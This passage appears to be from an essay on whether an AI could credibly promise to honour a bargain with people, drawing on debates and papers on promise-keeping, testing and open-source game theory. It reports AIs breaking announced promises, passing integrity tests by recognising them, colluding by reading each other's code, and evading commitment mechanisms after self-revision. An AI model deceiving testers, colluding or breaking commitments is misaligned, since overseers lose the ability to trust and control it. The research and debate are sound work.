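TsviBT, who discusses the plan with Kaarel, doubts that an honourable agent *should* keep such a promise. He imagines making one to aliens who eat their own babies. He would act as if he were deeply committed to honouring it, then check whether he ought to keep it once he was wiser. He expects he would often decide not to, because he wants fewer babies to be eaten. He would generally keep his promises to other people, but because he cares about those people, not because a theory of rational choice requires it. He did go back on one major commitment in the past decade, after thinking it over, and believes he was right.

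This objection is harder to answer than the worry that the successor will become selfish or careless. The successor might understand the situation better than anyone who made the bargain, and break its word for good reasons. TsviBT also asks what the successor would lose by breaking its word. If the bargain left a solar system to a machine that wants only to make paperclips, a wise successor might take the solar system back and find that no other reasonable agent blamed it.

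Kaarel replies that an agent could become less honest in new dealings and still keep the promises it had already made. Of the two changes, only breaking old promises would ruin his plan, and he thinks that is less likely. TsviBT still thinks it quite likely when the promise is to strangers with repugnant values.

Kaarel's stronger reply is that people can commit themselves in more than one way. Someone committed to a career as a circus artist, or to taking over the family business, rarely asks whether some theory still requires it. Kaarel thinks he could perhaps "deeply re-architect" part of himself so that he cared about the task in the right way. A successor that cared in this way could review the promise as often as it liked and would still want to keep it.

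This answers the objection if the agent can do it. The rebuilt agent would also have a reason to protect that concern from further changes, like the chess program that evaluated rewrites by its present goal. But it has to care about exactly the right thing. Kaarel notes that any precise wording of the promise will turn out to be stupid, while a vague one, such as "be nice to us", leaves a lot to interpretation. An agent could care deeply about its promise to people and still interpret it in a way none of them would have accepted.

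TsviBT doubts that Kaarel could achieve this in ten years or even fifty, and doesn't think he should try. He thinks rebuilding yourself for someone else is a beautiful thing that people do with those they want to share their lives with, but a poor model for bargains between strangers. He expects more capable minds to find ways to commit themselves visibly without it.

Language models give some idea of how an agent might treat a promise that it doesn't regard as its own. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, told nine models that they had made announcements that the researchers had chosen for them. The models didn't do what was announced in 56.6% of cases, usually without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. A successor that feels no connection to its earlier self may treat that self's promises the same way. The comparison is loose,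 because the successor could remember making the promise and would have benefited from it.

### Checking the claim against other claims

People who want to make Kaarel's offer first have to find a suitable agent, and very few may exist. If 100,000 people out of about eight billion are suitable, that is one in 80,000. For 95% of those who pass a test to be suitable, the test could pass only about one in 1.5 million unsuitable people, even if it passed every suitable one. Kaarel would look at an agent's record of keeping promises, and at whether it had thought carefully about cases like Parfit's driver in the desert and reached the right conclusions.

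One commenter puts little trust in what agents write about themselves. In this commenter's view, people have little introspective access to what they will do. They write about strange situations in a detached frame of mind quite unlike the one in which they act, and they often write to gain status. The commenter therefore proposes trusting an agent's claim about honour only if its claims about many other traits have proved correct:

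1. Choose a trait other than honour, such as patience or generosity.
2. Check that the agent shows the trait in ordinary situations.
3. Ask whether it would and should show the trait in some very strange situation, and check that it believes its answer.
4. Put it in that situation and see what it does.
5. Repeat this with many traits and many situations.

An agent that passes has shown that it acts on its stated principles even in strange situations. If it also keeps its promises in ordinary life, and sincerely says it would keep one to aliens, the testers have some reason to believe it. They could run something like this test on an AI but not on a person, because nobody could have put Derek Parfit in the desert from his thought experiment, let alone 10,000 times with no memory of the earlier attempts.

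The testers need to check many different traits, because even ten thousand trials of patience would be evidence about only one. If an agent passes on every one of 59 randomly chosen traits, the testers can be 95% confident that its claims would fail for no more than about 5% of such traits. To get that figure down to 1%, they need 299 traits.

The testers also need situations that put as much pressure on the agent as the promise would. Someone may stay patient in strange surroundings because impatience would gain them nothing, but the AI would gain half a universe by breaking its promise. The test also covers only the agent as it is now. To extend it to the successor, the testers would have to let agents change a great deal between making a claim and acting on it, then show that the claims still came true.

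Today's models would probably do badly. Their descriptions of their own tendencies hardly match their behaviour, and Claude's record in Shi and colleagues' games shows how much a trait can vary between situations. Still, one advantage of the proposal is that an unsuitable agent could fail it.

### Passing by pretending

An agent that knows what the testers want can show every trait they ask about, so passing their tests is no evidence of honesty, no matter how many there are.

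More tests help if the dishonest agent sometimes mistakes a test for real life. If it has an independent 1% chance of making that mistake on each test, and gives itself away whenever it does, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests and less than a 1% chance of passing 500. But if every test shares a feature that distinguishes it from real life, the agent may recognise them all. A patient agent might also behave well even when it believes nobody is watching, because misbehaving for a small gain could ruin its chance at a much larger one later.

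Kaarel would like to study AIs that don't know the outside world exists, and look for a diary entry or a chat with a friend in which one of them decides, unprompted, to be honest from then on. He thinks the situation becomes "extremely cursed" if the AIs suspect that someone outside is looking for honourable minds, and he would ideally discard any simulated world in which they had worked this out. But AIs kept this ignorant would probably be less capable, and people would find it harder to understand minds that had grown up knowing so little about humans.

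He also opposes training an AI to pass integrity tests, because he expects this would mostly produce AIs that look honourable and then break the promise that matters.

### Ticking a box

Even among people, who mostly have some sense of honour, a promise can have little effect if it is too bare. *Bare promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2010) studies a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then repay the trust or take advantage of it. In earlier experiments of this kind, players could write whatever they liked to each other beforehand, and promises made them more cooperative. In this one, players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing. *Broken Promises*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that they behaved much as they did when they couldn't send messages at all.

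They wanted to find out whether people keep promises simply because they don't like saying false things. If so, the ready-made promise should have worked, since breaking it makes it just as false as breaking one in a player's own words does. They found only limited support for that explanation, and equally limited support for the idea that people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone.

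Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that the effects of promises don't depend only on what the promiser thinks the other person expects. People seem to want to keep promises for their own sake. The two results are compatible if people care about promises that feel like their own but care little about promises they made by ticking a box.

This matters for Kaarel's first premise because he infers that an agent who never lies will keep its word, and in this experiment a dislike of falsehood did little to make people keep theirs. Most of the players had presumably lied before, though, so they were not the agents he has in mind. The experiment also suggests an easy precaution: the lender can have a long conversation with the borrower and let it put the promise in its own words. Nobody knows whether this would help with a machine, and it would certainly give a skilled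 liar more opportunity to deceive.

### Why a superintelligence might not keep its word

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that a machine far more intelligent than people would have neither the feelings nor the incentives to honour an old bargain with them. They think human honour is an accident of evolution. A good reputation is useful to people who deal with each other repeatedly, but evolution could not easily produce a creature that worked out when its reputation was at stake. It was simpler to give people a dislike of cheating, which they feel even when cheating would benefit them. An AI could calculate the value of its reputation directly. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger, as when European settlers broke treaties with Native Americans.

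They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if people have trained them to talk like honourable humans, but expect an AI to stop keeping them as it becomes far more intelligent. They compare the successor to an adult who feels no obligation to keep a promise made at age four. The comparison seems a little unfair, because the AI in Kaarel's plan would be about as capable as an adult human when it promised, and adults do repay loans they took out at eighteen. But the gap between that AI and its successor could be far wider than the gap between a person at eighteen and at forty.

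Their more important argument is that even if the AI can bind itself, people can't tell whether its claim to have done so is true, a lie, or a sincere mistake about what it will become. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000, you should buy only if there is more than an 80% chance that the car works. Honest salesmen lose business because you can't distinguish them from dishonest ones, and their assurances don't help. Some salesmen are honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most likely kind of AI is similar, and would keep its word only to those who could tell in advance whether it would.

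Kaarel answers that an agent wants offers even from people who can't read its mind, so it has a reason to be honourable towards them too. It could falsely claim to be honourable, but in a society of such agents, lying about its own policy would make it hard to think and plan with anyone. TsviBT replies that agents who are all alike may talk sincerely about honour in very general terms but mean little by it when they meet someone different.

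The two sides are closer than they first appear, since both views imply that the bargain would probably fail if someone offered it in the near future. Kaarel accepts that most AIs would break the promise, and that people would need to understand an AI very well to choose a good one. He thinks they might learn how to make an honourable AI with something like a century of work, and that a company racing its rivals "wouldn't come close". Yudkowsky and Soares think people would have to look at a young AI and work out how the superintelligence it grows into would decide. They know of no way to do this, and they warn against relying on tools the AI itself supplies.

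### Would the agent trust its successor with its own goals?

An agent that can't predict its successor faces a risk itself, even if it has made no promises. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI it came from for the same reasons that it threatens people. In his example, people train an AI to make paperclips by bending metal, and it comes to value the bending itself. It then trains a better version of itself, which discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The new version is an improvement by the standard of the original training, but it is a disaster for the first AI because it will take all the metal.

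AIs can pick up unintended goals like this. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to collect keys and open chests in a world with more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Its behaviour in training had been consistent with wanting to open chests and with wanting keys. Similarly, an AI that has made promises only to people who could check on it might have learned to keep its word, or merely to avoid getting caught breaking it.

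Salib thinks what an AI does will depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and giving a successor the goals it wants. He expects them to come in that order, because most people can recognise the danger, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody knows how to reliably control a successor's goals. A rational AI would then put off improving itself until it had the third ability. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". That condition makes the prediction hard to test while companies decide when to train the next model.

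If Salib is right, an AI that satisfied Kaarel's first and third premises might refuse the offer, since it could not honestly say what its successor would do. His argument also suggests that the lender should ask a borrower eager to improve itself how it knows that its successor will still care about the borrower's own projects. If the borrower has no answer, it has no grounds for saying that its successor will care about the loan either. A good answer would be encouraging but not sufficient, because a borrower could preserve all its projects and still have no interest in returning anything.

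Kaarel thinks the AI's task is far easier than the one people face when they build a new mind, because the AI can test changes on a copy and move slowly. The only change it needs might be to run faster. Salib has doubts about these methods too. If an AI wants *itself* to bend as much metal as possible, an exact copy is a competitor. A mind that runs much faster would find the outside world very slow, and might come to want different things. Small changes have already caused trouble, as when the coding agent added notes about fixing bugs and then accepted far more harmful requests. Testing on copies would catch problems that appear quickly, but not ones that take a thousand years to develop.

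### Commitments that don't depend on self-reports

Some researchers have looked for ways an agent could bind itself without anyone having to believe what it says. Moshe Tennenholtz proposed one of the simplest in 2004, for programs that can read each other's code before they act. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other program would then defect too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that this is brittle because the code has to match exactly. Two programs that do the same thing but differ by a comma would both defect.

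Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues found a sturdier version called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let $C$ be the statement that both cooperate. If there were a proof of $C$, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. We can therefore prove $\Box C \rightarrow C$ from the programs' code, and $C$ then follows by Löb's theorem. The same theorem that stops an agent from approving its successor here lets two programs cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

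This has been much harder for real programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read their opponents' code, but the top finishers ignored it because analysing it was so unreliable. Language models are better at analysing code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models answered more than 85% of questions about such programs correctly, and populations of models settled into approximately stable strategies. However, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) warns that AIs that can condition their behaviour on information about each other might use this ability to collude against human interests.

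The main weakness for the lender, which *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions, is that an agent can change its code after someone has inspected it. A self-improving borrower does this at every revision. It could bind itself to let one fixed network decide about the computers, and the lender could then test that network as often as it liked. But the network would be no wiser in ten years than it is today, and the borrower's successor might find a way around it.

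*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers several other devices, mainly for AIs dealing with each other:

- **An arbitrator.** A far more capable system could examine an agent and judge whether it means to keep its word. It would be expensive, and greater ability may not be enough. People have billions of neurons and still can't fully explain a worm with 302.
- **A chain of trust.** If A can read B, and B knows C well, A and C can make an agreement through B. The lender would need a B that it understood and that also understood the borrower's successor.
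- **An automatic mechanism.** A simple device that responds to fixed conditions is easy for outsiders to understand. It can also go wrong in conditions nobody foresaw, as when unusual weather set off false alarms in systems for detecting nuclear attack.
- **A delegate.** An agent can appoint another whose interests favour keeping the bargain, but it must first convince everyone that it won't interfere with the delegate.
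- **Reputation.** A record of kept promises proves less if the stakes keep rising, because even a dishonest agent has reason to be honest while they are low.

The last point weakens the lender's plan to begin with small loans. A commenter on the essay replies that if people stop treating honesty in small matters as good evidence, dishonest agents will have less reason to fake it, and it will become better evidence again. The two effects should eventually balance, though the commenter doesn't say where.

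The same commenter suggests using the early dealings to arrange for many small decisions later rather than a few large ones. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives similar advice about promises people make to AIs, favoring deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. The lender could apply this by lending the computers a month at a time, keeping the next month's machines switched off until the last month's are returned, and ending the loans while the borrower still needs the machines.
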